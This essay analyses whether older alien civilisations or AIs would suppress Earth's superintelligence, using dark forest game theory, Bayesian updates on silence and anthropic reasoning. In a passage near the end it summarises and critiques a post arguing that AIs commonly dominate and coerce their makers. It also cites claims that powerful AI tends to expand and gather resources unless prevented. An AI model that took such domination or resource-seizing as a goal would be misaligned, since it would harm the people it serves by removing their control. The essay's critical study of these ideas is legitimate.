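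Hanson's result and the lock-in argument conflict mainly because they assume different amounts of variation among settlers. Selection can favour fast settlers only if settlers differ in ways that their descendants inherit. If every probe carries an exact copy of one set of goals, there is little variation for selection to act on. Hanson's model applies if several independent groups launch probes, or if one group lets its colonies rewrite their goals. A power that wants to stay united therefore has its best chance of ensuring this before the first launch, while everyone who could send a probe still lives around one star.

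### Are old civilisations more likely to be singletons?

Singletons may be more likely to survive than divided civilisations, even if they rarely form. Rival powers can destroy each other in a war, and competition may push them into dangerous experiments that a single power could forbid. If divided civilisations die out more often for these reasons, singletons will make up a growing share of the survivors.

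Suppose that one civilisation in ten becomes a singleton. Suppose also that, every 1,000 years, a divided civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself and a singleton has a 0.1 per cent chance. These figures are invented, but they show how the effect builds up.

| Time since the civilisations formed | Divided ones still alive | Singletons still alive | Singletons as a share of survivors |
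|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 100,000 years | 37% | 90% | 22% |
| 500,000 years | 0.7% | 61% | 91% |
| 1 million years | 0.004% | 37% | 99.9% |

Nearly all of the oldest powers in a galaxy could then be singletons, even if most civilisations never produced one. If so, Earth could still be headed for many powers, because the survivors would be unrepresentative of young civilisations.

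The argument depends on singletons being safer than multiple powers. They may not be, since one mistaken policy or a fight for central control could ruin everything at once. If both die out at the same rate, the age of the universe doesn't favour either.

Survival could also favour peaceful groups of powers. Hanson's paper quotes an argument by the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman that aggressive civilisations don't last long after inventing weapons of mass destruction, so the survivors are those whose members already respect other groups. Sagan and Newman concluded that societies old enough to settle the galaxy would be the least likely to conquer it. Selection against war could therefore leave several lasting powers as easily as one.

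The greatest danger to divided civilisations also comes early. While everyone lives on one planet, a single war can kill them all. Once they have scattered among many stars, rivals are safer from one another because a prepared defender is hard to wipe out, and only a disaster that could cross interstellar space would still threaten them all. The figures in the table are based on the extra risk lasting a million years, but it might last only a few centuries. In that case, the outcome depends on how many divided civilisations die before they spread. Assuming every singleton survives, the share of singletons rises from 10 per cent to only 18 per cent if half of the divided civilisations die, and to 92 per cent if 99 in 100 do.

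## Whether an older power would want to stop Earth's AI

An older power could probably wreck a civilisation that still lives on one planet with very little effort. It is much harder to say whether it would want to. Some people expect it to treat a new superintelligence as a threat and stop it early. Others think it might welcome one, and on several accounts it would take little interest in Earth.

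### The motive to suppress a rival

Humans with radio telescopes are no danger to a civilisation millions of years older, but a superintelligence built on Earth might become dangerous. It could quickly close most of the technological gap and then scatter into moving habitats that would be hard to destroy, so the older civilisation could stop it easily only before that happened.

A cautious older power would worry about Earth's AI even if it trusted humans' intentions, because they could build a dangerous one by accident. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) argues that a sufficiently powerful AI will tend to expand and gather resources to an extreme degree unless its designers carefully prevent it. Even if most advanced species don't want to expand, their accidents with badly designed AI could be among the largest phenomena in the universe.

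A power that lives slowly has even more to fear. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers craft that travel so close to the speed of light that a year in the galaxy takes less than an hour on board. For the passengers, the three centuries from the first steam engines to today's AI would last less than two weeks. The paper concludes that such civilisations would have a strong motive to hide, or to send out probes that destroy possible enemies in advance. (The second idea goes by the name of the Berserker hypothesis.)

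Hanson's post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* suggests a different motive. If our descendants value the rules that a world government lets them enforce, they may ban distant colonies, because a single group that escaped and kept expanding could undo all the government's other successes. An expanding alien newcomer could do the same, so such a government would have reason to police its neighbours as well as its own people.

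In a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that if aliens are hiding from us, the most logical time for them to reveal themselves is when humanity nears superintelligence. Vladimir Nesov replied that this requires a power that prevents rivals yet leaves the stars unused. Few powers would do both, because one that worries about rivals would normally want the stars too, if only to deny them to others. Hanson's home-bound government is one of the few that would.

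### The dark forest

The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, expects the older power to be an AI. If AI on Earth improves itself, forms a singleton and eventually spreads through the galaxy, and if Earth is typical, the same could have happened elsewhere. One of his two reasons for thinking such an AI would be dangerous is the *dark forest hypothesis*, named after a novel by Cixin Liu in which civilisations hide because others destroy any that they find.

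The hypothesis assumes that nobody can be sure of a distant civilisation's intentions, and that a weak civilisation may suddenly become stronger than those watching it. AI fits the second assumption well, since an observer many light-years away would learn of an intelligence explosion only years after it happened.

Naudé presents the choice as a game in which an alien power has noticed Earth. If the alien power strikes, Earth loses everything and the alien power gains by never having to fear Earth. If it does nothing, Earth may either leave it alone, in which case neither side gains, or strike first and destroy it. Striking is therefore better for the alien power whatever Earth would have done. In a companion game, Earth's best move is to stay silent.

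The result of this game follows from its assumptions. A strike always works and has no witnesses, and the attacker loses nothing by striking and gains nothing from leaving a neighbour alive. *Dark Forest Theory* shows that two of the usual premises, that civilisations put survival first and that resources are finite, are not enough to produce a dark forest. Two civilisations that fit both premises could still live in peace if each could reliably verify the other's goodwill. Code inspection, which Yudkowsky suggested for treaties between AIs, might make this possible if each side could be sure it was seeing the code the other was actually running.

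Hiding may also be pointless. The LessWrong post *dark forest theories* argues that a civilisation with the energy of a whole star could easily send self-copying probes to every system in its galaxy within a few million years, and would then find newcomers before they had invented any way to hide. But a ruthless power that had done this could have found life on Earth hundreds of millions of years ago, and would have had no reason to wait for humans to evolve before acting.

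Naudé's other reason is that resources are finite, so an old AI may want to colonise Earth's neighbourhood before someone else does. A power with this motive would have taken the stars rather than stayed hidden to watch us. To explain why it isn't here, Naudé suggests that settlers may have missed our part of the galaxy, may not have arrived yet or may hardly ever exist. In all three cases, the danger lies in the future, and we should expect no interference now.

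Naudé also acknowledges that the whole argument may rest on attributing human fears to machines. AIs didn't evolve under the pressures that made humans suspicious of strangers, so they might prefer to collaborate or to avoid one another. A very advanced AI might also make everything it wanted from local materials and study the rest of the galaxy from home. He nevertheless concludes that humans should develop AI faster to narrow the gap with older civilisations. But if one of those civilisations were waiting to attack until Earth developed superintelligence, faster development would only bring the attack forward.

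### Striking when someone may be watching

Naudé's games have only two players, but a real power could never be sure that it had found everyone. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies a power that wants to survive as long as possible and has located one neighbour. It can strike the neighbour, collaborate with it or do neither. A third party that the power has not noticed might see what it does and attack or help it in response. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments that Dam examined leave out such third parties.

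In one example, the neighbour is a known aggressor that attacks at every step and succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If nobody else acts, a power that strikes can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 steps out of three, against 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is therefore worth 0.722 steps. But in the worst case, the reactions of unseen parties could make striking worse than doing nothing by almost 0.9 steps. Striking is the better choice on every possible view of those parties only if the chance that one of them acts is no more than

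0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9) ≈ 0.445.

Dam proves that this threshold is below one half for any course of action if unseen parties might be close enough to respond at the next step. Above the threshold, whether a strike is the right choice depends on what the power believes about parties it has never seen.

The threshold also falls as the power looks further ahead. In the same example, it is 0.398 when the power considers the six steps after its decision and 0.039 when it considers two hundred. The fall towards zero assumes that an unseen helper could make the power almost certain to survive each step. Under that assumption, a power that hopes to last for billions of years would need to be very confident that nobody was watching before it could ignore the possibility of witnesses.

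But Dam's result is a weaker argument for restraint if all the possible witnesses are far away, because a witness can't respond until it has seen the strike. If no response can arrive before the fifth step after the decision, the six-step threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768.

Unseen parties can also make a strike safer than it looks. In another of Dam's examples, striking reveals the power to a weak enemy, which attacks at once. A much stronger enemy is then less confident that it will find the power alive, so it uses its only attack elsewhere. The power can expect to be alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, but only 1.97 if it does nothing. Dam therefore recommends neither striking nor restraint.

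Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, are more optimistic. They argue that if we observed one civilisation nearby, there would probably be many others we hadn't observed. Something might then be preventing them from attacking each other, and two civilisations that both believed this could avoid a war that neither wanted. According to Dam, they do not specify this mechanism. It could be mutual deterrence among many powers, or a single ruler that punishes attackers.

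### Why a power might want Earth to succeed

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom also starts from the idea that someone much more powerful probably exists, but suggests that they may want humans to build superintelligence. The argument has these steps:

1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. Some regions may be outside its direct control.
3. It may still care what happens in them.
4. It may be able to influence them indirectly.
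5. Its members may share norms.
6. Humans would have practical and moral reasons to follow those norms.
7. Humans should therefore build superintelligence that will follow them too.
8. The host may want humans to build such a superintelligence.

The fourth step is the least familiar. Suppose people on Earth care about what happens in a distant region that the host controls. The host could predict how they will behave and treat that region better or worse accordingly. If they expect this, the host's wishes can affect what they do even though it never contacts them.

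The fifth step can hold even if the host isn't unified. Bostrom allows for a middle case between full unity and open conflict, in which the members are independent and have unrelated aims. The members might become more alike as they develop, perhaps because all advanced societies take advice from similar AIs. They might also cooperate by predicting one another's choices. Even enemies can share a norm. For example, two countries at war might both welcome an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

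The final step depends on how little humans can do now. We don't know what the norms are, and we have almost no power beyond Earth's surface. A superintelligence could probably work out the norms and act on them across a much larger region. If it fully shared the host's aims, it would even shut itself down on concluding that the host would prefer this. A merely cooperative superintelligence could still be a useful trading partner, but the host might not want a quarrelsome superintelligence.

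Bostrom adds that the host might care less about a new AI's exact goals than about how easily they can be satisfied. Humans would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, which makes them easy to bargain with. An AI that always wanted more resources would be a worse neighbour. If failed attempts to align AI with human values usually produce such an AI, the host may hope that humans solve alignment before they build superintelligence. It might accept a short delay to allow this, but not one likely to prevent superintelligence forever. Bostrom thinks a six-month global moratorium is more likely to become permanent than a six-month pause by one leading developer, whose rivals would eventually catch up.

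The host would have the most reason to want AI on Earth if it couldn't reach Earth, because a cooperative superintelligence would be its only means of acting there. But then it couldn't interfere with our AI anyway. A host that could reach Earth would need our AI less, since it could do the work itself. It might still want a trading partner, or it might hold back out of respect for our freedom to choose.

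Critics object that the argument needs five assumptions, each depending on the one before. Advanced civilisations must be rational in roughly the human sense, be able to coordinate over enormous distances, and have stable preferences about the universe as a whole. Some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. Even if each assumption had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of all five being true would be only about 33 per cent.

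The first of these is less secure than it may seem, since animals solve the problems of their own environments well without anything like human reasoning, and an alien mind might do the same on a larger scale. The last is difficult too, because no amount of intelligence can reveal from first principles whether anyone else exists. The word "norm" is also questionable, since a rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort is simply domination. Humans would have practical reasons to obey such a rule, but the moral reasons would be much weaker.

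### Powers that stay small, wait or turn inward

Nesov's objection is weaker if some powers have good reasons to leave most stars alone. Sergey Ivliev describes such a case in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026). The title refers to a threshold at which a civilisation's AI can run, repair and extend industry away from the home planet and launch probes to other stars. Ivliev guesses that humans are 50 to 200 years from reaching it.

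Past the threshold, a civilisation can store copies of its knowledge and its living things around other stars, as insurance against disaster at home. Ivliev says this is rational when

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance, per billion years, of a disaster that would wipe out a civilisation without backups, *V* is the value it places on surviving and *c* is what the backups cost. If the backups cost a billionth of everything the civilisation has, and it values its survival as much as everything it has, they are worthwhile even when *p* is only slightly more than one in a billion. (The formula assumes that the backups would work.)

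Sending probes to nearby stars would take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe at 1 per cent of light speed has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of orbiting collectors in nine hours. Sending one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years would take less energy than humanity now uses in a day, not counting losses at launch. If each successful probe built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

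Ivliev expects the probes to hibernate, communicate rarely, avoid living worlds and copy themselves only within strict limits, a scenario that doesn't require a galactic empire. The astronomer Sergey Popov argued earlier in 2026 that rational AI would see no point in a galactic expansion driven by prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks at least some civilisations would still want backups.

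He concludes that old civilisations of this kind probably never arose close enough to reach us, since even their quiet probes should have arrived by now. If he is wrong, these civilisations would come close to what Nesov's objection requires, with a presence near most stars and hardly any use of the stars' energy. A civilisation that spends resources to guard against unlikely disasters might well count a hostile superintelligence among them, and by the same reasoning it should be willing to use a few resources to stop one.

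The *aestivation hypothesis* of Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković explains the unused stars by proposing that advanced civilisations may be sleeping until the universe is much colder, when the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information will be lower. A sleeping civilisation would have a strong reason to stop newcomers from taking the fuel it was saving. But the stars are burning that fuel now, so it should have put them out before going to sleep. Hanson and other critics have also argued that postponing computation has no special benefit.

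John Smart's *transcension hypothesis* is that advanced civilisations turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computers, and lose interest in the space around them. Smart adds that messages from older civilisations would make younger ones develop along the same lines, so the older ones would have a reason not to send any. A civilisation that turned inward wouldn't compete with us for the stars and would have little motive to interfere. Ivliev replies that a dense computer in one place still needs backups elsewhere. A newcomer that spread through the galaxy could threaten any such backups.

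Old powers might also hold back for moral reasons. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) assumes that old societies or super-AIs exist, or once did, and that they have developed morally as well as technically. Since they don't seem to have colonised everything, the paper suggests that humans probably shouldn't either. This inference depends on the assumption that such powers have existed, because a galaxy that had always been empty would look the same and would be no evidence about whether humans should colonise it.

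### When interference would be due

A power that wanted to interfere could do so when a civilisation built its first AI, when it was about to build superintelligence, or only when it tried to leave its solar system.

A power that acts early meets the least resistance but stops many harmless civilisations. If one AI-building civilisation in a hundred went on to produce a dangerous superintelligence, a power that stopped them all would stop 99 harmless ones for each real threat. That would matter a great deal to a power that hoped for new trading partners, but not to a berserker, which would have even less reason to wait for AI to appear than to wait for life.

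A power that waits until superintelligence is close can learn more about what kind of AI it will have to live with, but it may then have very little time to act. A monitor near Earth could watch the AI's values take shape if the takeoff lasted decades. In a sudden takeoff, the monitor would have to decide alone before any distant base could reply, and it might act too late if it misjudged the takeoff's speed.

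A power that cares only about territory could let Earth's superintelligence do whatever it likes at home and stop only the probes it launches, but it would have to stop every one. Suppose a probe leaves the Solar System at half the speed of light, and the nearest interceptor is five light-years away in the opposite direction. Light from the launch takes five years to reach the interceptor. Even at 90 per cent of light speed, the interceptor then needs almost another 19 years to catch the probe, which by that time is about 12 light-years from the Sun. The probe could have stopped at a nearer star and started copying itself long before then.

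Enforcing a ban on expansion would therefore take the fewest resources if the older power already had machines in the Solar System, but even those machines would have to overcome a superintelligence. A careful power might prefer to act just before superintelligence is developed, even if it had no objection to AI itself. This supports the LessWrong commenter's choice of date. Bostrom's host might choose the same moment, but to welcome a new member or give it advice.

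### Would one power or several be more likely to act?

A single ruler gets the whole benefit of removing a future rival and has no equal to fear. If it has searched its territory for millions of years, it can also be fairly confident that there are no hidden witnesses, though on Dam's assumptions it can never be certain. It is therefore the power most able to suppress newcomers if it wants to, but if it prefers restraint, nobody interferes with them.

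Several powers might deter one another, because each knows that the others could treat an unprovoked attack as a warning about how it behaves. But they might also act independently. If ten powers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of deciding to stop Earth's AI, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. With fifty powers, it is 99.5 per cent.

They might also each wait for another to act, which game theorists call the *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose that each of *n* powers gains *b* if anybody stops the newcomer, and that whoever acts loses *c*. If all of them use the same strategy, each will choose at random between acting and waiting only when the probability that all the others wait is *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody acts is then (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). If *c* is half of *b*, this is 25 per cent with two powers and about 46 per cent with ten. If *c* is only 1 per cent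 of *b*, it never exceeds 1 per cent, however many powers there are. A newcomer on one planet is so easy to stop that *c* would be small, so the dilemma would give Earth little protection. Fear of retaliation would protect it better, because the expected damage would add to *c*.

The other motives don't all work in the same way.

| Motive | A single ruler | Several powers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a future rival | Likely to act, since nobody can punish it | One may act alone unless it fears the others |
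| Enforce a ban on expansion | Likely to act, since one escape would defeat the ban | Likely only if they share the ban, or if one of them imposes it |
| Guard resources for later use | Likely to act if Earth is in its territory | The local owner would act; the others have less reason to |
| Protect backups | Might act if the new AI seems hostile | The same, though some may rely on others to do it |
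| Gain a cooperative partner | Likely to wait and act only against a hostile AI | May compete to win the new AI as an ally |
| Compute at home | Unlikely to act | Unlikely to act |

Rival powers might interfere to gain Earth's AI as an ally. Each might try to influence the AI's values before the others could, or defend Earth against a power that wanted to destroy it. A single ruler would lack this motive because it has no enemies that a new superintelligence could help it fight. More powers would then mean more interference, but less of it would be aimed at stopping AI.

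### Can anyone test these accounts?

One objection is that a flexible enough motive can explain anything. If nobody interferes with today's AI, someone can say the hidden power is waiting for superintelligence, and if nobody interferes then, that it is waiting for the first probe. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) introduces its discussion of alien AI with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's warning that such speculation may be "at best distracting and at worst irresponsible".

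The complaint is fair when proponents postpone the predicted date of interference after each failure, but a hypothesis with a date fixed in advance can be proved wrong. If humans build superintelligence and nothing happens, that will be evidence against the LessWrong commenter's version. But if the power destroyed us instead of revealing itself, nobody here would be left to record that the hypothesis was right.

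Ivliev's account is easier to test because it makes claims about objects. He predicts little or no waste heat on the scale of whole galaxies. If any old expansion reached us, he expects small, inactive machines on the Moon, among the asteroids or in stable orbits. He also suggests looking for brief, directed signals that don't repeat, and for unexplained patterns of energy use on nearby planets. A confirmed alien probe would disprove his claim that no such civilisation arose within reach, but support his view of what its expansion would look like. If thorough searches found nothing, that would support the first claim and leave the second untested.

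Bostrom's host is the hardest to test because some of its possible members live in regions that can never exchange a signal with ours, and no observation could rule them out. Those members couldn't stop a data centre on Earth, though, so only powers within reach matter to the question of interference. Anything such powers had stationed near Earth would be a physical object that a good enough search could find.

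## What the absence of interference implies, step by step

Nobody has yet searched the Solar System thoroughly for such objects, so the only evidence about interference is that people have noticed none. How strongly this supports one account of who is out there over another depends on how likely it would be under each. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is a way to calculate this.

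### Three hypotheses and one observation

Let N be the hypothesis that nobody is within reach of Earth, S that exactly one power is, and M that several independent powers are. *Silence* here means that nobody has observed outside interference with AI, so it also covers interference too subtle to notice. For each hypothesis H, Bayes' rule gives

P(H | silence) = P(H) × P(silence | H) / P(silence)

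P(H) is the probability of H before we consider the silence, and P(silence | H) is the probability of silence if H is true. We get P(silence) by multiplying the two for each of the three hypotheses and adding the products.

The numbers here are invented for illustration. N has a prior probability of 0.90, because models of cosmic history imply that near neighbours are unlikely, and S and M have 0.05 each. Suppose a lone power has a 0.3 probability of interfering. Under M there are five powers, each with the same probability of interfering, and they decide independently. The probability of no interference is then 1 under N, 0.7 under S and 0.7⁵ = 0.168 under M. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for a lone power with a 0.9 probability of interfering.

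| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of silence | After | Chance of silence, bolder lone power | After, bolder lone power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: nobody | 0.90 | 1 | 0.954 | 1 | 0.985 |
| S: one power | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.037 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| M: five powers | 0.05 | 0.168 | 0.009 | 0.168 | 0.009 |

In the first version, S and M start out equally probable, and S ends up about four times as probable as M. In the second, M ends up about 1.7 times as probable as S. In general, silence favours one power over several only if a lone power is more likely to hold back than several powers are to all hold back.

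If five powers decide independently and each has a 70 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is about 17 per cent. The absence of interference therefore favours S if a lone power's chance of holding back is higher than that. It always favours S when the several powers decide independently and each is as likely to interfere as a lone one would be. With ten powers at 70 per cent each, it favours S by about 25 to 1. The result can change if a lone power is more likely to interfere than one with rivals, as it might be with no equal to fear, or if the several powers don't decide independently.

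These ratios also have to be combined with the starting odds. Someone who initially thought M ten times as likely as S would still favour M by about 2.4 to 1 after the first calculation.

Silence never raises the probability of S or M relative to N, because an empty region contains no one who could interfere. Even if a ruler were certain to hold back, its probability relative to N would stay the same. In the example, the probability of such a ruler would rise from 5 to 5.2 per cent, entirely because M becomes less likely. Silence is therefore not a good reason to believe that a restrained ruler governs our region unless one already found that fairly likely.

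### If interference isn't due yet

A power might intend to interfere but not have done so yet, because it is waiting for superintelligence or for the first interstellar probe, or because news of our AI hasn't reached it. Let *h* be the chance that nobody ever interferes under a given hypothesis, and *d* the chance that any interference would have happened by now. Then

P(silence | H) = 1 − *d* × (1 − *h*)

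If *d* is 1, this is the original calculation. If *d* is 0, silence is certain under every hypothesis, so it isn't evidence for or against any of them. The table uses the first set of numbers and assumes that all the powers are waiting for the same event.

| Chance that interference would have happened by now | Probability of N after silence | Odds of S to M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.954 | 4.2 to 1 |
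| 0.5 | 0.926 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 1.06 to 1 |

If *d* is 0.1, the absence of interference barely changes the probabilities. Even 0.1 may be too high for a power that cares only about self-replicating probes or has no machines near Earth.

A short listening period weakens the radio evidence in much the same way. Spahn and Teufl count only the 65 years or so in which people have been able to detect signals. For a planet 300 light-years away, this means that its inhabitants must have been transmitting at some time between 365 and 300 years ago. If planet *n* has a chance *pₙ* of meeting this condition, the chance that we would have heard from at least one planet is

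*p* = 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)(1 − *p₃*)…

Across a wide range of assumptions, they found a median below 0.42, so hearing nothing favours an empty neighbourhood over the inhabited one in their model by less than 1.7 to 1. When they assumed that life usually takes as long to reach a space age as it did on Earth, the median was below 0.06, and the ratio falls below 1.07 to 1. The formula treats planets as independent, so it doesn't cover civilisations that have agreed to keep quiet.

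### If several powers restrain one another

Independence is also what makes silence so unlikely under M. Suppose instead that there is a chance *t* that the five powers deter one another completely, and that otherwise they decide independently as before. The chance of silence under M becomes

*t* + (1 − *t*) × 0.168

The probability of silence under M exceeds 0.7, the figure for a lone power, when *t*, the probability that deterrence works, is above about 0.64. If *t* is 0.8, silence is about 1.2 times as likely under M as under S. If deterrence is only partial, it would have to reduce each power's chance of interfering from 30 per cent to about 7 per cent for silence to be equally likely under M and S.

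It is hard to say whether deterrence could be that effective. Wiblin points out that a war between galaxies would be visible across the observable universe and might bring in third parties. He also advises a mature civilisation to keep hidden weapons so that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. Earth has no such weapons, so any deterrence that protects it must come from the other powers. They might not care about Earth, or might never learn that an apparent accident in a data centre was an attack.

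Several powers could also hold back because they share a rule, perhaps one that a first civilisation taught them. If the five always made the same decision, the chance of silence under M would be 0.7, the same as under S, so silence wouldn't be evidence for either.

### Does the empty sky imply domination?

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a 2026 LessWrong post, draws a much stronger conclusion than these calculations support. Its evidence is the lack of visible large civilisations rather than of interference, but the same rule applies.

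According to the post, we see no alien civilisations either because humanity is the first or because something universal stops civilisations like ours from growing large enough to see. Humans may be early, in which case whatever stops civilisations needn't be so strong, but it is much harder to argue that we are first, so the post focuses on the second explanation. The post argues that a civilisation will build artificial general intelligence before it expands far, and that only an AI that dominates its makers could then hold them back.

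The post considers coercion more likely than persuasion or extermination. Persuasion would have to work on everyone, permanently, and after extermination the AI would itself have to choose to stay small. The post advises researchers to be sceptical of plans for a good future without a dominating AI, and to consider how to make such an AI's rule humane and stable.

The first explanation, that we are first, is too narrow. An empty sky requires only that no large civilisation is visible from here. In Hanson's model, no AI restrains the expanding civilisations, but they spread so fast that few observers see them coming. Civilisations may also be rare.

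The absence of nearby civilisations also explains an empty sky better than domination does. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations have arisen close enough for us to see them if they grew large. If an AI dominates each one and has a 99 per cent chance of keeping it small, the chance that all 1,000 stay small is about 1 in 23,000. If no AI dominates them and each has a 50 per cent chance of staying small, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. An empty sky is therefore far more likely with domination than without it, but it is certain if there are no civilisations to see. If these three possibilities start out equally likely, an empty sky raises the probability that there are no civilisations to see to above 99.99 per cent.

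A follow-up comment defends the argument on the grounds that, without domination, we would need two explanations, one for the absence of biological civilisations and one for the absence of their AIs. This is true if there are many civilisations, but if civilisations are rare, their rarity explains both absences.

The 1-in-23,000 problem disappears if one ruler restrains the whole galaxy, because then only one decision matters. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering considers a version of this, in which the first civilisation wanted to keep the cosmos pristine and built hidden probes to attack anyone who tried to colonise it. The essay calls the idea far-fetched, since few people on Earth hold such values. The existence of a galactic ruler would also be a different claim from the LessWrong post's, which is about AIs that dominate their own makers.

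### What Earth's survival shows about hostile powers

Wiblin's inference is more modest. A civilisation that used the energy of a whole galaxy could easily have destroyed Earth, so Wiblin considers our survival good evidence that no such civilisation exists anywhere near our galaxy, or at least none that wants to eliminate competitors.

Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.90 for no alien power, 0.05 for a peaceful one and 0.05 for a hostile one that would certainly have destroyed Earth by now. Our survival rules out the hostile power and raises the other two probabilities to 0.947 and 0.053. The odds between those two are still 18 to 1, so our survival isn't evidence for either over the other. It also isn't evidence about whether there is one peaceful power or several.

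Wiblin also argues that an attack in the next 1,000 years is very unlikely because there has been none in the past billion. If we take that record at face value, we can be 95 per cent confident that attacks happen no more than three times per billion years on average. The chance of one in the next 1,000 years would then be at most about three in a million.

But this assumes the danger is the same in every period. A power that attacks planets with life has had hundreds of millions of years to act. One that attacks planets with radio has had about a century, and one that attacks planets with advanced AI has had a few years at most. If AI is the trigger, the lack of past attacks is almost no evidence about the next 1,000 years.

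Distance gives a better reason for Wiblin's conclusion, since a far-off power without machines nearby couldn't respond to our technology within 1,000 years.

### Histories that leave nobody to ask

The selection effect also weakens the absence of past interference as evidence. However dangerous the universe is, we could only have found ourselves on a planet that nobody had destroyed or taken.

Suppose that in a safe universe nobody destroys planets like Earth, while in a dangerous one somebody destroys nine in ten of them before intelligent life appears. Intelligent life on the surviving planets sees a quiet history in both universes. If we take our existence as given, our quiet history is therefore no evidence of safety. But if we allow that we might not have existed, our existence favours the safe universe by 10 to 1, because it was ten times as likely there.

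Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who rely on observed frequencies systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that would leave no observers. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts that we couldn't discover such an event in our own past but denies that this biases estimates based on the historical record.

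Crawford asks whether, if technological species have been common, it isn't odd that life on Earth has evolved for billions of years without obvious interference. On the first way of calculating, it isn't odd at all that there was no interference that would have prevented us from existing. But it would still be odd that nobody left a visible base on the Moon or a message in orbit, since humans could have evolved anyway and found them.

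The same distinction makes the recent AI period better evidence than the distant past. A power could openly stop AI and still leave billions of people alive, so we could have observed that outcome. People also existed at the start of the period, so someone in 2012 could have estimated the chance of outside interference by the end of 2026 and then waited to see whether it happened, which nobody could have done before life began.

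Interference that killed everyone would still leave no one to record it, so some selection effect remains. Suppose each power's 0.3 chance of interfering includes a 0.1 chance of killing everyone. A cautious reasoner might count only histories with survivors. The chance of silence is then 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 under S and 0.7⁵/0.9⁵ = 0.28 under M. Silence in this period still favours S, but by 2.7 to 1 instead of 4.2 to 1, and N rises to 0.944 instead of 0.954.

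The same choice arises in models of expanding civilisations. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook runs the calculation in two ways, one using as evidence that we see no expanding civilisation and the other using only the fact that we don't live inside one. If such civilisations stop newcomers from arising, the fact that we don't live inside one is equivalent to the fact that we exist.

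### Two ways of counting observers

The disagreement about our existence is part of a wider dispute over how to reason about being one observer among many. The two main rules are the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) and the *self-indication assumption* (SIA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, such as all civilisations at our stage. Under SIA, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who might exist, which means multiplying the probability of each possible world by the number of observers like you in it.

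SIA can overturn the conclusion of the example at the start of this section. Suppose that civilisations like ours are 1,000 times as common in a universe where one older power is within reach as in one where none is, and 5,000 times as common where five are. SIA then multiplies the weight of S by 1,000 and that of M by 5,000. After updating on the silence, N has a probability of about 1 per cent, S 45 per cent and M 54 per cent. Most of the change comes from counting observers, since the silence itself still favours S over M.

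This assumes that N means life is rare. Nobody would be within reach if civilisations were common but never left home, too, and the self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly favours that possibility. The argument comes from Katja Grace, whose *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010) applied three principles for this kind of reasoning, at most one of which can be right. It found that they imply a higher risk of human extinction than people would otherwise expect, though the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gave different results for some settings.

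Reducing Suffering compares two possible worlds. In the first, a planet has a 1 in 10¹² chance of producing a civilisation like ours, which then has a 1 in 10 chance of colonising space. In the second, a planet has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing such a civilisation, but colonisation is impossible for some unknown reason. The essay gives the second world prior odds of 1 to 1,000 relative to the first. Because the second world has 100 million times as many civilisations like ours, SIA makes it 100,000 times as probable as the first. The essay warns that uncertainty about the whole method should greatly temper this conclusion.

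*SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the filter depend on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy and the universe are. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* also raises an objection, which its author later withdrew.

Reducing Suffering also rates explanations of the silence under both rules. For SSA, it uses a group that includes both machine minds and evolved creatures.

| Explanation | Plausibility before counting observers | Under SSA | Under SIA |
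|---|---|---|---|
| Life or intelligence is rare | High | High | Low |
| An older civilisation kills newcomers but hasn't reached us | Low | Low | Low |
| A power forbids expansion and leaves the stars unused | Low | High | Medium |
| Others are here but hide and watch us | Low | Low | High |

SSA counts against hidden watchers because, in a universe with many machine minds, it would be surprising that we aren't among them. This doesn't count against them under SIA, which favours hidden watchers because they allow many planets to produce people like us. SSA favours a power that forbids expansion, because most matter then goes unused and there are few machine minds.

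The absence of alien interference limits how common we should expect civilisations to be under SIA. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) estimates that about 1.74 × 10¹⁶ planets could have produced a civilisation able to reach our galaxy by now. If each does so with probability *f*, the probability that none has arrived is (1 − *f*) raised to the power 1.74 × 10¹⁶. Under SIA, we multiply this by a factor roughly proportional to *f*, because worlds where civilisations are more common contain more people like us. The product is largest when *f* is about one in 1.74 × 10¹⁶, or 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷, which means that on average about one civilisation would have had time to reach us. SIA therefore favours civilisations being about as common as they can be without making their absence here very surprising.

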